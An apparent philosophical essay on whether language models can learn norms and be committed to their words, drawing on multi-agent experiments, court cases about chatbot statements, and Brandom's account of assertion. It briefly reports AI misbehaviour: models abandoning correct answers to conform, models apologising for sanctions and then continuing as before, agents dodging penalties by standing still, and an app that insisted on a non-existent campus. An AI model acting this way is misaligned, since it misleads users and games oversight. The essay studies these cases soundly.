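*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies norms about wording instead of movement. A newcomer and two established agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), does better if it can read the others' reasoning. The others, both running on GPT-5 nano, share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message satisfies a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "drendal" in place of "and". Otherwise they reply only "No response." There are 48 such norms. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

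With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out, and tested four versions. The first edits the message to match transcripts of the established agents. The second writes down a guess at the norm and then applies it. The third compares accepted messages with rejected ones. The fourth infers what each of the other agents believes the norm to be. These modules raised norm-following considerably, but the results depended on the model running them. On average, messages satisfied the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 nano.

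Part of the improvement may come from hints in the modules' instructions. The newcomer had instructions to re-establish dialogue if others would not engage, but these did not mention a norm. Most of the modules' instructions did mention that the established agents were following one, and the version that edits directly had instructions to match their way of writing. Being able to find and follow a norm after being told that one exists is useful, but Wynn and colleagues mean more than this by normative competence.

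The errors also suggest that the modules often picked up surface patterns. When Qwen3 8B edited messages directly, it followed the rule to begin them with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The rules differ only in the nonsense word, so a system that understood one should have followed the other about as often. Models in Kripke-style tests of arithmetic showed a similar weakness when the numbers got longer but the rule stayed the same.

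### Copying what nobody requires

Wynn and colleagues next gave the established agents personal habits that had nothing to do with the norm. In one run, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, and the irrelevant habits included using a star, the word "side" and the nonsense word "velmish". The module wrote a rule that required all four. In general, modules that followed the norm better also copied more of the irrelevant habits. Modules that took sanctions into account copied these habits somewhat less, but still copied them.

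Children also copy pointless actions, possibly because they take them to be norms. However, Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied fewer of these actions when copying had a downside. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell for nearly all the modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the answer and the norm.

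A test in NormGym seems to show the opposite. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model never identified the habit itself as the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six norms. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a certain door. For one of them, it treated the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

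Differences in design could explain much of this. In the café, a red X follows immediately after a particular move, and the newcomer can see other agents break the norm and get marked. In the debate, the established agents always comply, and the newcomer can't tell from "No response" what its message lacked. A newcomer that copies all four markers will always get in. To find out which one matters, it would have to leave them out one at a time and risk being shut out, and it has little reason to do that when copying has no drawback. This explanation doesn't cover the experiment with the word limit, where copying did have a drawback.

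The two papers also score agents differently. Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits directly, whereas a NormGym newcomer could copy the pauses and still get full marks if it reached its goals in time and didn't break the norm. Li and colleagues also chose norms that a strong model had already mastered. Their other results are closer to Wynn and colleagues' findings. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were ones the café did not have, such as areas to keep out of. Neither paper varies these design features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models.

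### Conventions that nobody wrote

In both of these tests, the researchers wrote the norm. Ashery and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Anagnou and Salge use as a case study, let language models arrive at a convention themselves. In each round, two of the 24 agents each pick one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five rounds and is not told that it belongs to a larger group.

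If a fraction p of the others use a certain name, an agent that picks it can expect

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points. When all ten names are equally common, this comes to −35. Once 60% of the others use the same name, picking it is worth 40, so an early lead tends to grow. The populations reliably settled on one name, and which name it was varied between runs. Populations also favoured some names in a way that individual agents did not.

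Anagnou and Salge conclude that this convention passes their three tests for a norm, though it only weakly passes the last, that another run can end differently, because of the bias towards certain names. They also point out that the researchers gave the agents the points and told them to maximise their score. The experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not what norms they would form without that reason.

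A follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026) complicates this conclusion. They simulated large populations choosing between pairs of competing words, with choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above that threshold, the shared word is no longer a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition. This is strange, because an agent in the large population still loses 50 points whenever its word does not match. The definition's last test seems to measure how open the outcome was at the start, which is different from whether the agents now hold one another to it.

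Their other case study concerns conformity. Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people had to answer an easy question after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. They gave a language model a list of wrong answers from fictional participants, and the model often gave up its own correct answer. Anagnou and Salge argue that this is not a norm among the models, because the fictional participants are lines of text that cannot react. They think the models learned the tendency from text by people whose communities rewarded agreement.

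Sanctions may still be able to influence the tendency. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026), five of six models conformed more when other people's approval would matter to a human, such as when the vote was public or would count in a performance review. But Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before, so they want researchers to measure what agents do rather than what they say about it.

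### Learning a norm and being bound by it

Because the norms in NormGym and the debate are arbitrary, a high score would be good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar norms from interaction, but weaker evidence that it has a normative attitude. The newcomer in the café can move or wait but cannot object when someone else breaks the norm, and the newcomer in the debate cannot impose a refusal of its own. Neither experiment has an equivalent of the child who corrects Max. A closer equivalent would have a model that has learned the norm watch a second newcomer break it, with the option to speak up but nothing to gain by doing so. In a control, the same move could be made by an agent that was only passing through to clean the floor.

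The sanctions in the café are also never mistaken, because the software gives an agent a red X exactly when its move breaks the norm. A system that only predicts the marks will therefore behave just like one that understands what the norm permits. To tell the two apart, an experiment would need some wrongful marks, like the beating of the man who had brought his leaf. One could then see whether the newcomer treats such a mark as an error or changes its guess about the norm to fit.

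Even a perfect score would not show that the newcomer was bound by anything. Li and colleagues' comparison systems include a route-finding program that knows the norm and rules out every forbidden move. The program completed every task without a violation, but it is hard to believe that it had an obligation to anyone to comply. A human spy could likewise master a community's customs without accepting any of them.

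Failing to learn a norm also doesn't show that an agent isn't bound by it. The man who took the queen's shilling had enlisted before he understood what he had done, and a driver who can't understand the local parking signs still has to pay the fine. Who is bound by a norm depends partly on whom the participants hold to it. Brandl and colleagues mention a study in which three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, although they protested against moral wrongs by anyone. An outsider who broke the rules would have escaped correction even if they knew the game perfectly.

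In the café, the other agents do not hold the newcomer to anything. They follow scripts that route them to their own goals. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the red X comes from the software, and none of the other agents reacts.

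## Whether a language model can itself be committed

In the simulated café, nobody held the newcomer to anything. Real customers sometimes try to hold someone to what a chatbot has told them, and courts have had to decide who is bound by it.

### Who answers for a chatbot's words

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.

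In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in British Columbia, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found the suggestion remarkable, since the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The award was twenty dollars too low. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which makes $1,640.36, but Rivers wrote $1,630.36, and he made another ten-dollar slip when he added up the reduced price of the first flight. His order settled what the airline had to pay, not what the tickets had cost.)

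Later courts have disagreed about whether the company is bound. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a 9 June 2026 decision in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check for themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

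The Hangzhou Internet Court had reached the opposite result in January 2026. A man had asked an AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app kept saying that the campus existed when he challenged it. After he produced proof, it told him that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there, and the court ruled against him. It held that the app could not make a binding declaration of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. He had also not shown that the mistake harmed him.

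The lawyer Ivy Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, takes the ruling to mean that an AI system cannot be anyone's agent or representative. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom Heaton cites, think the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies when a company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on someone who seems to speak for it. The doctrine might well cover a chatbot with the company's branding and an official role.

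The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Moffatt spent money based on what an airline's chatbot said about the airline's own fares, whereas the imaginary campus did not lead the man in Hangzhou to change any plans. None of the three courts treated the software itself as bound. But courts decide who has to pay, and they can fail to recognise a commitment that exists, as English courts arguably did with married women's debts. So although the rulings are good evidence of how present institutions treat chatbots, they are weak evidence about whether a chatbot could itself be committed.

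The Hangzhou app produced all the words a person uses to make a commitment. It made a claim, stood by it when challenged, and offered compensation if it was wrong. If the app still made no commitment, something other than the words was missing.

### Speakers that cannot take the blame

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think the missing element is responsibility. Following Brandom, they treat assertion as an action for which the speaker is answerable to others. Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot assert anything and that their outputs are not testimony.

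They compare these outputs to the squawks of a parrot, Brandom's example, that has learned to produce "That is red!" in front of red things. Someone who knows that the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading. But she is relying on a correlation, not on a claim that the parrot would have to defend. In their view, a machine's output becomes a reason to believe something only when a person vouches for it. If the output proves false, that person cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine. This may be unfair, since she may have had no way to check the output.

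The argument depends heavily on the premise that machines cannot be responsible. Sparrow and Flenady defend this premise by arguing that people can hold something responsible only if they can conceive of it as feeling remorse, and that a machine has no face or body that would let anyone tell its remorse from irritation. They admit that this is controversial and add that any other reason for denying responsibility to machines would work equally well. Any such reason would logically suffice, but some would hold for longer than others. For example, if the reason is that today's chatbots forget their promises, it will not apply to a chatbot that remembers them.

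The parrot also differs from a chatbot because it cannot move from "red" to "coloured" or rule out "green". Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT sometimes can, but reply that it cannot stop when a traffic light turns red, or answer for failing to stop. Engineers could connect a language model to a driverless car, which can stop at a red light. The only remaining objection would then be that the model cannot answer for failing to stop, which is the premise about responsibility again.

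In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Mirco Sambrotta (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by asking how anyone learns to follow a rule. He begins by noting that *Nature* and two editors' associations opposed listing ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility, even if it can contribute to science. He thinks this position is unstable. If mastering a language means taking responsibility for what one says, a system that cannot take responsibility has not mastered a language.

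He argues that a learner can follow rules only if others can treat its mistakes as mistakes, by praising and blaming it, and it can improve in response. He thinks machines fail this test because they cannot appreciate a response as a punishment or a reward, though he allows that future systems might. But his standard changes. At first he says blame matters because it lets people influence one another's behaviour, and a low score in training certainly influences a model. Later he also requires the learner to appreciate the blame, which Sellars's toddler may not do when her parents correct her use of "red".

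In a later paper, *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026), Sambrotta puts the difference partly in the teacher's attitude. Someone who corrects a child takes her to have committed herself to something and to owe a better answer, whereas feedback in training only adjusts a model's statistics. He is probably right that people who rank a chatbot's answers don't think it owes them anything. But their attitude could change without any change in the model. Sambrotta would still deny that the model was committed, because he holds that models respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together. That is premise 4 again, and the experiment with Robin and the worksheet is some evidence against it.

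In Fenoglio's version, whether a language model can be committed depends on its position, not on how it learns. He holds that three things keep it out of the required position. Only the people who receive its outputs enforce standards of correctness. Only people bear the consequences when someone acts on those outputs. And an output has no standing until people take it up, so an answer that nobody reads is not a move in any conversation.

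Fenoglio applies this to experiments on introspection, in which researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal states and tested whether the model reported it. Current models sometimes do, but unreliably. He argues that even a perfect report would show only that one state causes another. It would not put the model in a position where it had to answer for the report, and he writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion".

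### Understanding without feeling

Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) is on the other side of the debate. Sambrotta cites it for the proposal that sapience (Brandom's word for conceptual understanding) may occur without sentience (the kind of awareness animals have).

Brandom's account of meaning allows such a view, because the relations between claims that it relies on don't involve feelings. A chatbot can conclude from "The swatch is vermilion" that the swatch is red, refuse to call it green, and withdraw "red" after being told about the lamp. If Ben had corresponded for years with a stranger who did the same in her letters, he would count her as committed to what she wrote without first finding out whether she felt anything.

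A critic can reply that Ben assumes that the correspondent who wrote last month's letter will also answer his complaint about it, that she would mind losing his trust, and that she could complain about him in turn. All of these assumptions might be false of a chatbot, though none of them is about sentience as such.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger claim, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations of what it does and use assumptions about how mental states are connected to infer what else must be true of its mind. Their criticism of sceptics who dismiss such a system as "just" some mechanism resembles the parity argument. But if Brandom is right, even having a belief involves being answerable to others. Anyone who wants to use Cappelen and Dever's conclusion against Fenoglio would therefore also have to show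 that ChatGPT is answerable in this way.

The opposite extreme is that a chatbot makes no claims it could answer for. Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models do not plausibly have. They add that the outputs still seem meaningful and can give people knowledge. On Brandom's account, the lack of an intention matters less than this suggests. The recruit who took the queen's shilling enlisted without intending to. But others already recognised him as able to enlist, and nobody recognises a chatbot in that way.

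### In the game without playing it

Several views fall between these extremes, holding that a chatbot does something in a conversation but does not commit itself. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by them. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a chatbot shows norm-sensitivity by apologising and mentioning the replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. If a user corrects it about the capital of Australia, it apologises and says Canberra, but it may say Sydney again in the next conversation. Leighton takes this to show that the model never took responsibility for the mistake. He thinks its outputs can serve as commitments in a conversation, but that those commitments belong to the developers, the company that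 deploys the model and the user.

Leighton is right that current chatbots often fail to carry a correction over, but his definition of responsibility is too strict. It requires a speaker to recognise her utterance as her own commitment, which Brandom calls acknowledging it. But people undertake commitments without acknowledging them, as the recruit did. Leighton can fairly require only that the speaker be able to acknowledge commitments, as the recruit could once he had woken up and heard what he had done.

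The philosopher Pete Wolfendale compares a chatbot's outputs to rumours. A rumour comes out of a diffuse social process and may express nobody's intention, yet people can interpret it, doubt it and trace where it came from. He describes the models' position with a phrase that Doug Belshaw uses as the title of his summary of the argument, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. On this view, people differ from current models in that others can ask people for their reasons and change their minds. The comparison with rumour explains how words can matter to a conversation when no single speaker vouches for them. It fits less well when there is someone to question. Nobody can ask a rumour what it meant, but Moffatt could have asked the chatbot how to apply, and could certainly ask the airline.

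Other philosophers have asked what kind of speech act, if any, a chatbot performs. Sambrotta's commentary reviews their answers, and Air Canada's chatbot is a useful test of each.

One answer is proxy assertion, in which a person or company asserts something through the chatbot, as they might through a press officer. This fits the airline case well. Sambrotta objects that in most conversations with chatbots no identifiable person or company is responsible for the content, which is roughly what the Hangzhou court found about the invented campus. So the account is plausible for some chatbots and not for others, depending on who deployed them, where, and for what purpose.

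Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, like children learning to talk. Brandom's example of such a child is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. She does not grasp what follows from her words, such as that she should pick up her favourite toy and leave, so she is not really claiming that there is a fire. A chatbot, by contrast, can list everything one should do in a fire, but it has nothing of its own to save. The comparison also leaves out the child's future. Adults treat her as a little more answerable than she is, partly because this helps her become so, and she will still be there to answer for herself when she is older.

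According to Sambrotta, Butlin and Viebahn also require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that others be able to sanction the asserter. The airline's chatbot plausibly met the first condition, since its job was to tell customers about fares. The second is harder to meet. Moffatt could sanction the airline by taking it to a tribunal, but it is hard to think of anything Moffatt could have done to the chatbot.

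Mallory's answer is that users engage in make-believe, treating the output as if someone had asserted it, without having to be deceived. This account can fit Moffatt, who was not pretending when paying for the tickets, because people often convey facts through pretence. A witness might use a salt cellar and a pepper pot to show how two cars collided, and her listeners learn something about the cars. If she puts the salt cellar in the wrong place, the mistake is hers. Likewise, someone who accepts Mallory's view can still hold the airline to its chatbot's output, because the airline put the chatbot in front of customers.

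Sambrotta prefers to call the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack an agent able to take on what assertions involve. They resemble a wedding in which everyone says the right words but the couple isn't married because the officiant had no authority to marry them. The comparison suggests a remedy, though, because a registrar's authority comes from other people, who can appoint someone who previously lacked it.

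### If people confer the standing

Fenoglio himself describes normative standing as something that people confer through scorekeeping. If scorekeeping is enough, people could confer standing on a chatbot. Suppose the members of a housing cooperative let a chatbot schedule their washing machines. They accept its decisions, complain to it when it double-books a machine, and expect it to make amends with an extra slot, which they sincerely say it owes them.

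Fenoglio could accept this, since he leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system a position. But then his three conditions describe how people treat language models at present, and he cannot also claim that the conditions hold regardless of what the models are like or what people do. Standing would also be very easy to grant. The members could just as well agree that the washing machine itself owes Ana clean clothes, complain to it and wait for it to make amends, but most people would say they were joking or confused.

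The natural explanation is that a washing machine can't take in a complaint, weigh an excuse or make amends. If so, the members' agreement is not enough, and the thing they recognise must have certain capacities. Brandom's own theory supports this, because it holds that recognition must be reciprocal. Whatever gains standing must therefore be able to recognise others, and recognising is an act. If capacities matter, behaviour matters too, because there is no better way to test whether something can respond to a complaint than to make one and observe the response.

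The positional view therefore faces a dilemma. If recognition alone confers standing, people can give a model standing by recognising it. If standing also requires something else, a model's behaviour is evidence about whether the model meets that further requirement.

Fenoglio can reasonably reply by separating eligibility from position. Someone who keeps immaculate accounts becomes a club's treasurer only if the members elect her, and one would find out whether they did by looking at their behaviour, such as whom they send the bills to. On this reading, he is right that no performance by a model proves that it is committed to anything. But the accounts are a good reason to elect her, and a model's performance could be a good reason to recognise it. People who now say that English courts were wrong to refuse recognition to married women rely on a similar argument, since those women could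 plainly make promises, keep them and answer for breaking them. If capacities had no bearing on standing, it would be hard to say what the courts had overlooked.

His treatment of conventions among models raises the same difficulty. When 24 agents settle on a shared name, as in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, Fenoglio denies that they have formed a norm, because the convention's standing depends on people taking it up at some stage of oversight. But the villagers' rule about the leaf was a norm without a visiting scientist's endorsement. If the agents' convention does need outside endorsement, the agents must lack something that the villagers have, and the difference would lie in the agents themselves rather than in their position.

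Ben's assumptions about his correspondent suggest that, to be committed, a speaker might also need to last long enough to be held to its word, face sanctions that matter to it, and be able to hold others to account. The laundry chatbot can serve as a test.

### Something that lasts

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana on Monday that she can have machine 2 at six on Friday. If anything other than a person or an organisation owes her the machine, it could be one of three things.

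The model's weights are a poor candidate for the thing that is committed. The same weights may be in use in thousands of other conversations at that moment, including one in which the model promises treasure while playing a pirate. Nothing in the weights marks the promise to Ana as one to keep. The cooperative might replace the model with another supplier's on Wednesday, and Ana would still expect the machine on Friday.

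The conversation is at least hers alone. While it lasts, she can hold the chatbot to what it said a few lines earlier, and it will often correct itself. But a commitment for Friday requires someone who is still bound by it then, and the conversation ended on Monday evening.

The remaining candidate is the character, meaning the laundry assistant with its name, its rota and its record of what it has told people. The character survives a change of model much as a bank survives a change of staff. The bank can owe money decades after everyone who signed the contract has left, because it keeps records and its new employees treat them as binding. The laundry assistant resembles the bank in this respect if it checks every request against its record and refuses to give Ben machine 2 at six on Friday.

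Leighton anticipates this move and answers that retrieving a record isn't the same as owning a commitment. A model that concludes in one conversation that an action is right, and in another that it is wrong, is under no pressure to reconcile the two. To be responsible, he says, it would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as constraining what it does later, and defend, revise or retract it when the two conflict. These requirements are sensible, and a researcher could test for all of them. Leighton is less clear about whether a machine could ever meet them. He says that the gap is conceptual and that better training will not close it. But he also says that he is describing current systems, which lack an "architecture" for keeping commitments, and engineers can change a system's architecture.

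The other possible bearer of the commitment is the organisation, which was clearly the right one in Moffatt's case. Air Canada's web page and its chatbot gave conflicting information. Because Rivers took both to speak for the airline, he could ask why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. If the chatbot had been a speaker in its own right, the conflict would have been a disagreement between two sources rather than an inconsistency. The cooperative could likewise take responsibility for everything its chatbot says, and Ana's claim would then be against the cooperative. This is often the better arrangement, because the chatbot owns nothing, while the cooperative can buy her a token for the launderette.

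Corporations nevertheless show that the idea Rivers found remarkable is not absurd in itself. Air Canada is a separate legal entity with no mind apart from the people who run it, yet it can owe Moffatt money. A legislature could presumably register a chatbot as a company of some kind. But a company that breaks its word has assets that a court can seize and officers who have to explain themselves. If Rivers had accepted the airline's argument, Moffatt would have had a claim for $650.88 against something with no money to pay it. People also give a corporation its capacities by speaking and deciding for it. A chatbot produces its own sentences, so the example of corporations does not settle whether it could be bound without people doing the rest on its behalf.

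### A penalty that matters

After a week of double bookings, the members could restrict the chatbot to two of the four machines. The chatbot would then lose status, as the intruder does in losing the right to attend the festival. This seems to satisfy Butlin and Viebahn's condition that others be able to sanction the asserter.

However, the intruder presumably liked festivals, or at least could have. It is less clear that losing two washing machines is bad for a chatbot. Anagnou and Salge describe a stake as something that a participant acts as if it cares about. The chatbot would have a stake in this thin sense if it took more care when its powers were at risk, warned members of clashes in advance and asked for the other machines back after a month without mistakes. The penalty points in NormGym would probably not be enough by themselves, because some of the simpler networks there learned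 to avoid them by standing still.

For Sambrotta and for Sparrow and Flenady, a thin stake is not enough, because the chatbot still could not suffer or feel remorse. A person without remorse is a difficult case for them, since a man who has never felt guilty still owes the bank its $10,000. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that remorse need only be conceivable, and that people can conceive of it in him because he has a human face and body. But a debt probably should not depend on what people can imagine. His ability to understand that he owes the money and arrange to pay it seems more relevant.

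Corporations have no feelings either, but fines work on them because shareholders and managers mind losing money. So the one who minds a sanction need not be the one who is bound, but in a corporation somebody does mind. A toddler, too, minds a frown, even before she knows what she did wrong. When the laundry chatbot loses two machines, that may be bad for nobody except the members who now have to run them. This is a better reason to doubt that the chatbot is committed than the claim that it only tracks patterns. It is not conclusive, because Ana also uses a commitment to know what she can rely on and what she can demand if the chatbot lets her down. A chatbot that reliably made amends could give her both without minding anything.

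### Holding others to account

Holding others to account looks like the easiest of the three abilities for a model. The laundry chatbot can tell Ben that he ran twenty minutes over and shorten his next slot. If he says the door jammed, it can check the machine's log and give him the time back. This exchange includes a challenge, an excuse and a decision about whether the excuse is good enough, which is most of what Ben and Ana did over the swatch.

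According to Fenoglio, only the people who receive a model's outputs enforce standards of correctness. He could point out that Ben decides whether to put up with the chatbot's ruling and that the members can always overrule it, but the same would be true of a human caretaker's ruling. He could also point out that the chatbot's rulings count only because the members set up the arrangement, but then his view no longer requires anyone to take up a particular output. If the chatbot gives machine 3 to Carla at midnight, the slot is hers before anyone has read about it.

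The chatbot still differs from the caretaker. If Ben lies about the door to a caretaker, he wrongs her as well as the neighbours who lose their slots, but if he lies to the chatbot, he seems to wrong only the neighbours. In Brandom's terms, the members recognise the chatbot only in part. They accept its authority to apply the rota's rules to them, as tennis players accept the verdict of an electronic line judge, but they don't treat it as someone they are answerable to or can owe anything.

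Children have claims on other people years before they can press them with any skill. A father who promises his two-year-old an ice cream owes her one, although she cannot yet tell an excuse from a reason. The chatbot can already press a claim about every slot on the rota, but those claims all belong to other people. To have claims of its own, it would probably need to be something for which things can go well or badly, and its skill in running the rota is little evidence that it is.
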